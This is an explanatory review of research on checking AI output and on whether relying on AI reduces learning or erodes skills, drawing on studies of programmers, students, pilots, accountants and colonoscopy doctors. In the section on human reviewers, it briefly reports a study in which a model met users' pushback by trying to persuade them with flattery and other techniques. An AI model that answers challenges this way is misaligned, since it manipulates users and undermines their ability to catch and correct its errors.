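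In the rule, *c* goes up and *d* goes down as the easy errors disappear. If 1% of outputs are wrong and an error costs $20,000, a check that catches 80% of errors is worth $160, but one that catches only 20% is worth $40, which is less than the $50 it costs. Under the rule, that check isn't worth doing, even though each output carries an expected loss of $200. The output still isn't safe to use, so the person needs a better check or another way to do that piece of work.

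Programmers face a similar problem. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for code that used things that don't exist, such as plausible-sounding software packages. In most of the failures, looking up the invented package or function, or running the code, would have exposed the error. But in 18% of the hallucinations about plausible inventions, the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it, which a check against a list of real packages would not catch. In the three models that hallucinated least, 29% of the hallucinations came with some warning that something was wrong, compared with 4% in the two oldest models. If that pattern holds elsewhere, better models will help people more in deciding what to check.

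AI can do some of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working step by step with search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its overall score, which also counts false alarms, was 55.0%, and the two figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false. All five models struggled with the subtler errors. GPT-5 is more than a year old and newer models probably do better, but with that many false alarms, a person still has to sort through the warnings.

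### Does a human reviewer improve on the AI?

When the AI is better at a task than the person, adding the person can make the results worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses the largest review of the question, in which Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with an AI did better than people alone. However, on tasks where the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by about half a standard deviation. Where the person was stronger, the combination did better than the person alone by slightly less than that.

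Most of those experiments used simple classifiers that predate today's language models, and their results varied greatly, so the averages are a poor guide to working with a current chatbot. The trial by Goh and colleagues had a similar result, though, with GPT-4 alone outscoring the doctors who could consult it.

A reviewer can do harm by changing correct outputs. Suppose she corrects 80% of errors but also spoils 1% of correct outputs. If a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, she misses 10 and adds about 10, so the total falls from 50 to about 20. If a better model makes only 10 errors, she misses 2 and still adds about 10, so the total rises from 10 to about 12. With the better model, her reviewing is slightly harmful, even though she is as skilled and careful as before.

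People may check a model's output less carefully when the model is more accurate. Margondai and colleagues describe a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed CVs with an AI's help. Those with a high-quality AI read the CVs less carefully, and made worse assessments, than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Their complacency cancelled the benefit of the better tool.

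The output of strong models may still be worth reviewing. Most of the experiments in Vaccaro's review measured people's judgement on the same question the AI had answered, whereas verification can bring in evidence that the AI didn't use, as it did in *Mata*. A doctor who phones the patient to ask about an allergy may improve on a model that diagnoses better than she does.

Arguing with the model is a much weaker check. Axios describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group professionals challenged answers they believed were wrong. The more they pushed back, the more the model tried to persuade them, using flattery and other techniques. A reviewer who changes an answer only after finding evidence against it will probably spoil fewer correct answers than one who relies on a feeling that something is off.

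Rules that require human review rarely make this distinction. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. He also warned that the policies can create a false sense of security. His criticism applies less to policies that require reviewers to check specific evidence, such as the cited case itself.

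### Checking long work by agents

AI increasingly works as an agent, carrying out many steps with files and software before a person sees anything. Even a very low error rate per step can add up to a high chance of an error somewhere in the job. If each claim in a report has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a report with 100 claims has a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

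Models score much lower on long legal assignments than on short legal reasoning tasks. On the short tasks, the best model was 88.56% accurate in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026). Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark gives an agent the kind of assignment a junior lawyer might get, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey’s Launch of LAB* (2026). Harvey wrote more than 1,200 of these tasks with over 75,000 grading criteria, or roughly 60 per task. In the first results, from May 2026, leading models fully completed fewer than 10% of the tasks. A task counted only if the work met every criterion, according to Baruo's *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (2026). By 19 November, the best model passed 27.08% on a version run by another firm, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), but the two versions may differ too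 much for a direct comparison.

An agent that passes only 27% of its tasks may still do nearly all of the work correctly. If each task has 60 independent criteria and the agent has to meet every one, it would pass 27% of tasks by meeting each criterion about 98% of the time. A supervising lawyer would typically receive a document that met nearly all the criteria, with no indication of which ones it missed.

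Software tasks show the same gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models complete some tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, but only half the time. Toby Ord, cited by Margondai and colleagues, found in METR's earlier data that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are about a quarter as long as those they complete half the time. If that ratio still holds, models complete tasks that would take a skilled person about seven hours 80% of the time, which is still far too low a rate for work that nobody intends to check.

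Long work is therefore worth checking, by the same comparison of costs and benefits that makes it reasonable to leave short answers unchecked. The top model on the Vals AI test took about 29 minutes and cost $10.55 per task, which is what a lawyer at $400 an hour charges for about a minute and a half. Suppose a full review takes the lawyer four hours and costs $1,600. Suppose also that half of the failed tasks, or about 36% of all tasks, contain a mistake that would cost $20,000, and that the review catches half of those mistakes. The review would then save an average of about $3,600 per task, more than twice what it costs.

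The agent still saves money if the lawyer would have needed ten hours to do the task herself. But checking now accounts for almost the whole cost of the finished work. Skipping the review saves $1,600 straight away, while any loss comes later and may fall on the client.

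## Do people learn less when an AI does the work?

A lawyer who spends four hours reviewing an agent's work knows what to look for because she used to do that work herself. A new lawyer at her firm may hand most of it to an agent from the first week. Whether the new lawyer learns to spot a needless concession depends on how much people learn from work an AI does for them.

Researchers have tested this mainly with students and other beginners. In a typical experiment, one group practises with an AI and another without, then both take a test without AI. People who took answers from the AI generally did worse on the test than people who had practised alone. AI that coached people through problems did no detectable harm, and in some studies it helped considerably.

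### Why effort matters

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is what they can still do later and in new situations. Practice that improves one can worsen the other. In a 2006 experiment, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. On a test five minutes later, the students who had reread the passage recalled 81% of its ideas, compared with 75% for those who had written down what they remembered. On a test a week later, the rereading group recalled 42% and the writing group 56%.

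Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but learning more durable. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of the evidence on AI and learning, Fan (2026) names three sources of useful struggle: recalling something from memory, monitoring one's own understanding and correcting errors. Suppose a student works out 5/6 − 1/3 by subtracting the tops and the bottoms, and gets 4/3. She notices that this is larger than 5/6 and looks for the mistake. By the time she reaches 1/2, she has learned why the denominators have to match and that she hadn't understood this before, both of which she would have missed if a chatbot had given her the answer.

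Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, go further and argue that people develop an ability only by attempting, failing and revising, so seeing finished work is no substitute. This is probably too strong for beginners, who can learn a lot from a good worked solution. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who had worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17% on maths problems, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. Effort can also be unproductive. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which students who received only prompts to reflect on their work revised it much less often than those given specific instructions.

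A score achieved with an AI doesn't measure how much a person has learned. Suppose a student solves 4 out of 10 problems alone and 9 with a chatbot. She may have understood the method or copied the answers. If she solves 5 on a later test without the chatbot, she has learned something. But if a similar classmate who practised alone went from 4 to 6, the student gained one point less than she would have without the chatbot. In most of these experiments, "harm" means learning less than a comparison group, so people can be harmed even if they improve.

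The distinction between performance and learning also matters for published averages. Fan cites a meta-analysis that found a large benefit from ChatGPT, 0.7 standard deviations, but the benefit was to performance. Reviews that separate the two find a short-term boost, with little certainty about whether it carries over to other work.

### Practising with an open chatbot

The best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students practised maths in three groups. One group had textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but with instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

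*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes four 90-minute sessions, each beginning with a normal lesson. The students then practised with their assigned resource and took an exam on similar problems without any resources. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, so they had a reason to try at both.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, but the GPT Base group scored 17% lower. These are relative differences, so if the textbook group had averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

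A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were working very well. Students with GPT Base wrongly believed they had learned as much as the others, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done.

Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor made answers harder to get, but Bastani and colleagues had also supplied it with correct solutions, so the trial can't separate the harm of getting answers too easily from the harm of getting wrong ones. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on high-school maths, so if wrong answers caused most of the harm, the result would now be out of date.

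### When the AI's answers are right

Later experiments with an accurate AI suggest that wrong answers weren't the whole problem. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people in the United States through an online research platform. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and get the right answer at once. Partway through, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and this group had to do three more problems alone. The others worked without AI throughout.

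Everyone could skip any problem, and pay did not depend on the results. The solve rate is the share of the three final problems that people got right, and the skip rate is the share they gave up on:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solve rate after AI | Solve rate without AI | Skip rate after AI | Skip rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
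| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To screen out people who couldn't do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and a simple attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the weakest participants were removed mostly from the group without AI.

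Excluding 43 people could account for the whole gap. If they had stayed in and solved about one final problem in ten, the solve rate without AI would also have been 0.57. A solve rate that low is plausible for people who had solved at most two of the twelve practice problems, though some of the 43 may have failed only the attention check.

In the second experiment, everyone took a short pretest before the AI appeared, and Liu and colleagues used it to exclude about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the comparison group. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 points to 6, which is still larger than chance would easily explain. The difference in skip rates could be due to chance. So the better-controlled experiment supports a modest loss in performance, and only the reading experiment provides good evidence that people give up more often.

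These people were adults who already knew some fractions, and they could hardly have forgotten them in 15 minutes. The comparison group had just solved similar problems without help, so they had more practice. The AI group may also have been less willing to try. In the reading experiment, the share of final problems solved was 13 percentage points lower among people who had used the AI, and the share skipped was 7 points higher, so giving up may explain about half of the gap.

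Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up. People who have been getting answers in seconds may come to expect problems to take seconds, so working them out feels like more trouble than before. People who never work alone also don't find out what they can do. The experiments didn't test either explanation, and a simpler one is that participants were annoyed at losing a useful tool without warning and had no money at stake. The comparison group in the second experiment also lost a sidebar, but it contained only solutions they had already seen, so they had little reason to miss it.

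### Answers or hints?

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people with AI how they had used it:

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Solve rate on the final problems | Skip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Not at all | 37 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| No access to AI | 277 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

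People chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may also be less inclined to try hard on the final problems. The results therefore don't establish that asking for hints protects people or that asking for answers harms them. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy problems are a poor measure of how hard people will work on difficult ones.

People who had access to the AI but ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who had no access. Both groups had worked almost entirely without AI, so it can't have caused most of that difference. The people who ignored it were probably more capable or more determined to begin with. Similar self-selection could also explain the 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

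To separate the two, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an AI that gives only answers or an equally accurate one that gives only hints. Bastani and colleagues came close with their two chatbots, but the chatbots differed in accuracy.

### Learning a new tool at work

Professionals are also beginners when they learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once, which none of them knew. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

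In Shen and Tamkin's study at Anthropic, the engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though reports often describe it as "17% lower". Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The engineers without AI had made more errors while working and had to fix them, and many of those errors involved the same ideas about Trio that later came up in the quiz. Shen and Tamkin think this practice made the difference. Their explanation is reasonable, and would be an example of a desirable difficulty, but the trial didn't test it directly because it randomized access to AI, not the number of errors people encountered.

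The AI group understood less and finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted them into six patterns of AI use:

| What the engineers did | Engineers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
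| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then let the AI take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

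The twelve engineers in the last three rows averaged about 69%, similar to those without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33%. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the engineers chose these patterns themselves, and each row contains very few people. Those who had the AI fix their errors were the slowest and scored the lowest. They may have learned little because the AI did their debugging, or they may have turned to it because they were already struggling.

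Everyday programming may now include less of the work that teaches people how code behaves. Software developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that with AI they read less documentation, step through code with a debugger less often, and lose track more often of what their code is supposed to do. They said they find and fix bugs about as often as before, but someone can fix a bug by pasting the error message into a chatbot without learning what caused it. The survey recorded developers' own impressions and doesn't show whether anyone's skills have changed.

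### When AI help improves learning

At Harvard, students learned more from an AI tutor than from a well-taught class. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) divided 194 physics students into two groups. In the first week, one group studied surface tension at home with the tutor while the other covered it in class. The groups swapped the next week for a lesson on fluid flow. The class used active learning, in which students work on problems during the lesson instead of listening to a lecture.

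Students took a test before and after each lesson. The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after working with the tutor, so the gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. Students also spent less time with the tutor, a median of 49 minutes compared with about an hour in class.

Kestin and colleagues built the tutor carefully. It led students through each problem one part at a time and was instructed to keep them actively involved. It drew on complete solutions so that it wouldn't have to work out the physics itself. Students could go at their own pace and get immediate answers to their questions, which a teacher with a full class can't offer.

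This result doesn't contradict the Turkish one, because the AI at the Turkish school did part of the students' work, while the AI at Harvard replaced a teacher and students still did the work themselves. The Harvard trial shows that a good AI tutor can teach well, but it doesn't show what happens when students can get the answers on request.

The Harvard gain may also be somewhat overstated. There were 174 test scores after the class but only 142 after the tutor. If the students who didn't finish at home were mostly less diligent, their absence would have raised the tutor's average. Students also took the final test straight after each lesson, so it didn't measure what they remembered at the end of term.

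A longer trial in ordinary schools found much smaller gains. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students at 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in maths spent their daily remedial sessions on the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor gave hints and asked questions but withheld the answers. Students in the other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other maths software.

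The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. For students who took part for a full year, the estimated effect was 0.14 standard deviations. Earlier research found similar gains from Khan Academy without AI, so the AI tutor may have added nothing.

Almost everyone used Khanmigo at some point, but the median student wrote to it on just one practice day in three, and in only 17% of the sessions that included a mistake. Only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what students learn when they do talk to this kind of tutor. It does show that withholding answers isn't enough to make students think with an AI, because they can ignore it.

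*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment in the same school district. More than 6,000 students used the same software, and some were randomly assigned to get structured AI help with the questions they got wrong. These students worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they needed fewer tries to reach a right answer after a wrong one. On a test a week later, the most encouraging results came from students who had the AI help and also had to master each exercise before moving on. These gains were only marginally significant and were mostly limited to material the students had practised.

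Adults can also learn more when they have an AI available. Fan describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people studied with or without an AI assistant and then took a test unaided. Those who used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. They again chose how to use the assistant. The gain came mainly from people who asked it to explain concepts, while people who used it to generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had it.

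Both these positive results and the negative ones have to be read with some caution. Fan cites an analysis of AI in maths education that found a moderate average benefit but also signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. In a review of 56 studies, only 21% had enough participants to detect the effects they tested for.

### What support agents kept when the AI failed

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) provides the best evidence of lasting gains at work. It covers 5,172 customer support workers at a large software company, who answered customers' questions by text chat. An AI built on GPT-3, an early large language model, read each conversation and suggested replies, which the workers could send, edit or ignore. The AI raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced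 workers.

New agents who had the AI from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. But the first group was using the AI when their performance was measured, so they might have been no more skilled than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could distinguish learning from reliance because the AI sometimes broke down for a few minutes or hours. During these outages, agents who had been using it still finished their chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before getting it. If they had merely been relying on the AI, they should have slowed to their old pace or worse. Agents who lost the AI after one month were hardly any faster than before they had it, while those who lost it after three months were clearly faster.

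The improvement during outages appeared only among agents who had followed many of the AI's suggestions in their first month. Those who had mostly ignored the suggestions were no faster during outages, even after months of access. This makes it less likely that experience alone explains the improvement, although the agents who followed the suggestions may have been keener to improve anyway.

The outage evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment in other ways. The company gave teams the AI at different times and didn't choose the order at random. Outages were rare, and the customers who wrote in during them may have had simpler problems. Agents seem to have sped up more during outages than when the AI was working, which suggests that the estimates are imprecise or that the chats did differ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured only speed, because they couldn't tell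 which of these individual chats had solved the customer's problem.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a newer randomized experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Weaker support agents again gained the most from an AI assistant, and the best agents did somewhat worse with it. The experiment could have been a better test of learning, but it measured the agents' work with the AI available and left long-run learning and deskilling to future research.

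### Who did the thinking?

The results mostly fit the idea that people learn from the parts of a task they do themselves. Students in Turkey who copied answers did worse on the exam, and students whose chatbot made them work through the problems did not. At Harvard, the tutor left the problem-solving to the students. Fan considers this the leading explanation but notes that nobody has tested it directly. Researchers can randomly assign a tool but not how someone thinks while using it. Someone can read hints without thinking about them, or take a full answer and check every step.

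The support agents look like an exception, since those who followed the AI most closely seem to have learned the most. Their job was different in ways that probably matter. They adopted only 38% of the suggestions on average, so they were constantly judging whether a reply was good, and they saw at once how the customer reacted. Much of the skill also lies in knowing what to ask and how to phrase it, which people can learn by copying a good example, whereas copying the answer to one fraction problem doesn't help with the next.

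The agents also kept practising without help, because the AI made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats even when it was working normally. A student with a chatbot open, however, can ask for help at any point unless a teacher restricts its use.

### How long do the effects last?

Nearly all of these tests took place within minutes of the practice, so they could miss delayed effects. In Roediger and Karpicke's study, students who practiced recalling a passage did worse than the other students after five minutes but better after a week. If answering problems unaided has a similar delayed benefit, the immediate tests understate how much people lose by copying. But people may catch up as soon as they have to do the work themselves, in which case the tests overstate the loss.

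The few delayed results conflict. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the people who had used the AI were still ahead after a week. Fan also describes an experiment by André Barcaui with 120 students, in which those who had unrestricted use of a chatbot while studying scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Both experiments let people use the AI as they liked, so the difference in timing alone is unlikely to explain the opposite results.

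In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform, covering a much longer period. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of maths problems that a chatbot can easily answer. According to Fan, their scores on supervised tests of what they remembered fell, while their unsupervised scores rose. This would be expected if students were copying answers at home. Rismanchian told FutureEd, an education think tank, that the same thing might be happening in "writing, science, everything". But the researchers couldn't tell which students used AI, and the study wasn't an experiment, so other changes in schools may have contributed.

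### Does it matter if the skill is no longer needed?

Learning less is a loss only if the person will need the skill. An engineer who will always have an AI to write her Trio code may have no reason to remember Trio's commands, just as most people no longer need to work out square roots by hand. A quiz without AI tests her in a situation she will rarely face.

Shen and Tamkin anticipated this objection. They gave little weight to writing code from memory and focused on debugging, reading code and understanding how the library works, because engineers need these skills to judge AI-written code. The 17-point gap is therefore mostly in skills that remain useful as long as people are responsible for the AI's output.

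A skill can be worth learning because other skills depend on it, even if nobody will ever pay for it. Liu and colleagues argue that although a calculator can do fractions, a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra. This is a good reason to worry about children, although the people in their experiment were adults.

The experiments show that some people learned less from one task or a few lessons, but none establishes never-skilling, where people never acquire the skill at all. A person who learns less from each task could still become an expert by doing more tasks, if the AI saves enough time. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, if the quiz score is a rough measure of learning, the engineers with AI would have needed to complete about 34% more tasks to learn as much as those without it, but the time they saved would have allowed for only about 9% more.

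Current agents can save hours on a single task, so a junior engineer could do many times more work than her predecessor. How much she learns probably depends on whether she reads the code and tries to understand it, which is the easiest part of the job to skip under a deadline. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* also points out that companies are already hiring fewer beginners. People who are never hired don't get this practice at all, so a future shortage of skilled engineers wouldn't by itself show that using AI had stopped people from learning.

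## Do experienced professionals lose skills they already have?

People who learned their job before AI arrived can't suffer from never-skilling, but they may forget skills they stop practising. The best-known evidence that AI causes this comes from Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel, and it covers only six months. Pilots and accountants have worked with automation for much longer, so they are a better guide to which skills fade over years, though the systems they used weren't generative AI.

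### Pilots without the flight computer

On a modern airliner, a flight computer follows the route and an autopilot works the controls while the pilots supervise. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours each.

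The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to steer turned off. When they descended to the airport without these aids, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 5 times out of 48, compared with once in 48 on autopilot, a difference that chance could explain. They struggled more in the hectic minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

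Pilots had more serious trouble with the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues took away the flight computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which all 16 had trained in but none still practised. They missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet, compared with under 1,000 feet for the altitudes they missed when flying the descent by hand. An error of nearly a mile probably means that someone skipped or misunderstood a step. Pilots also had trouble recognizing faulty instruments when the researchers secretly disabled the warnings. Keeping track of where the aircraft is and where it should be going is "flat-out intellectual work", Casner told Inside Science.

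A 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues found a similar split in pilots who stopped flying for four months. Casner's pilots hadn't stopped, and had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, but a computer had done the navigating. Their minds also wandered more when they had less to do. They reported thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, and 7% of the time when flying by hand with only the basic instruments. Their performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much their minds wandered when the automation was on.

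Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the study shows only that they were poor at some tasks without the computer. It is reasonable to infer that their skills had declined, since they had all once trained to do those tasks.

### Accountants without their software

Companies rarely remove automation that works, so few researchers get to see what people can do without it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) studies a Finnish IT company that did remove it. For more than a decade, specialized software had handled the accounts for the company's fixed assets, which are long-lived property, such as equipment, whose recorded value falls each year. In 2015 the company switched to a general accounting package that didn't automate this work, so the accountants had to do the calculations themselves,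 typically in a spreadsheet.

Some accountants who relied on software had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this kind of deskilling "latent" because it has no visible effect while the software is running. They also distinguish knowing what it means to write off an asset from knowing how to do it. An accountant who can still explain a write-off may not notice that she has forgotten the steps.

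The evidence consists of 18 interviews, which began more than a year after the change. The researchers didn't test anyone's skills, and in the first 13 interviews they found only two people who worked directly on fixed assets. Those two disliked the change and had to learn a new system at the same time, so they might have had some of their difficulties even if they had forgotten nothing. Earlier research on office automation is mixed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which auditors who had long used computerized decision aids knew less, and another study in which company-wide business software caused no loss of skills.

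Losing some skills seems harmless. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their own way, but this matters little for most drivers, because the device rarely fails and a wrong turn wastes a few minutes. The harm may go somewhat beyond lost time. Margondai and colleagues cite a study that linked habitual use of satellite navigation to a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years, though the study wasn't an experiment.

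The pilots had lost a similar skill, but they are still responsible for the aircraft when the computer fails. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen argues that people have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation, but that the loss becomes a problem when they remain accountable for work they no longer understand. This applies to the accountants too, because mistakes in a tax report can bring penalties for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant.

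### What the adenoma detection rate measures

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back. The doctor looks for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, a type that can turn into cancer over several years if it isn't removed. AI detection systems mark anything on the screen that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one.

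The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who examines 200 people and finds adenomas in 60 of them has a rate of 30%, whether each of those 60 people had one adenoma or five.

In 2014 Douglas Corley and colleagues reported that each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer in patients after the examination. If that relationship held exactly, patients of a doctor whose rate fell by six points would have about a 20% higher risk.

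The relationship may not hold for every kind of change in the rate. A letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), argues that the rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. Finding more tiny adenomas raises the rate, but nobody has established how much cancer this prevents.

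### The Polish study

Four Polish clinics installed an AI detection system in late 2021 for a trial in which the AI was on some days and off others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses the clinics' records to examine how well the doctors performed colonoscopies without the AI. The 19 doctors, called endoscopists, had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

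In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In roughly the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done on days when the AI was off. The 95% confidence interval for the fall, the range of true changes reasonably compatible with the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

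A change in patients is a more serious possibility, because the study compared two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may have tired the doctors. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and the extra ones seem to have replaced screening examinations, so the doctors may have been no busier than before.

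The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained. However, the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for American gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) thinks some differences between the two groups probably remained.

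The results on days with AI also suggest that something besides skill had changed. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had AI. In randomized trials, AI raised the rate by about eight points on average, so if the doctors had become worse only when the AI was off, their rate with it on should have been well above 28.4%. Perhaps they had become less careful even with the AI on, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. But the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% is small enough to be chance, so the comparison is inconclusive.

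The fall also varied a great deal between clinics. These figures follow from the numbers of examinations and detections that Budzyń and colleagues report:

| Clinic | Detection rate before AI | Later rate, without AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had started highest. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* interprets this kind of pattern as a sign that the best performers are at the greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues mention another explanation, regression to the mean. A clinic with an unusually high rate over three months has probably had some luck, so its rate will tend to be lower in the next three months, with or without AI. Without Clinic 3, the overall fall is 4.5 points,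 which could be chance. Removing the most striking clinic after seeing the results isn't quite fair, but doing so shows how much the overall fall depends on that clinic.

The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, with an average of 0.062 per examination before the AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. Margondai and colleagues report that critics find these results hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The results are somewhat reassuring for patients, but advanced adenomas are so rare that a fall of nearly half in the detection rate could have gone unnoticed.

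### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one. The study covered 5,013 examinations and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

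| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

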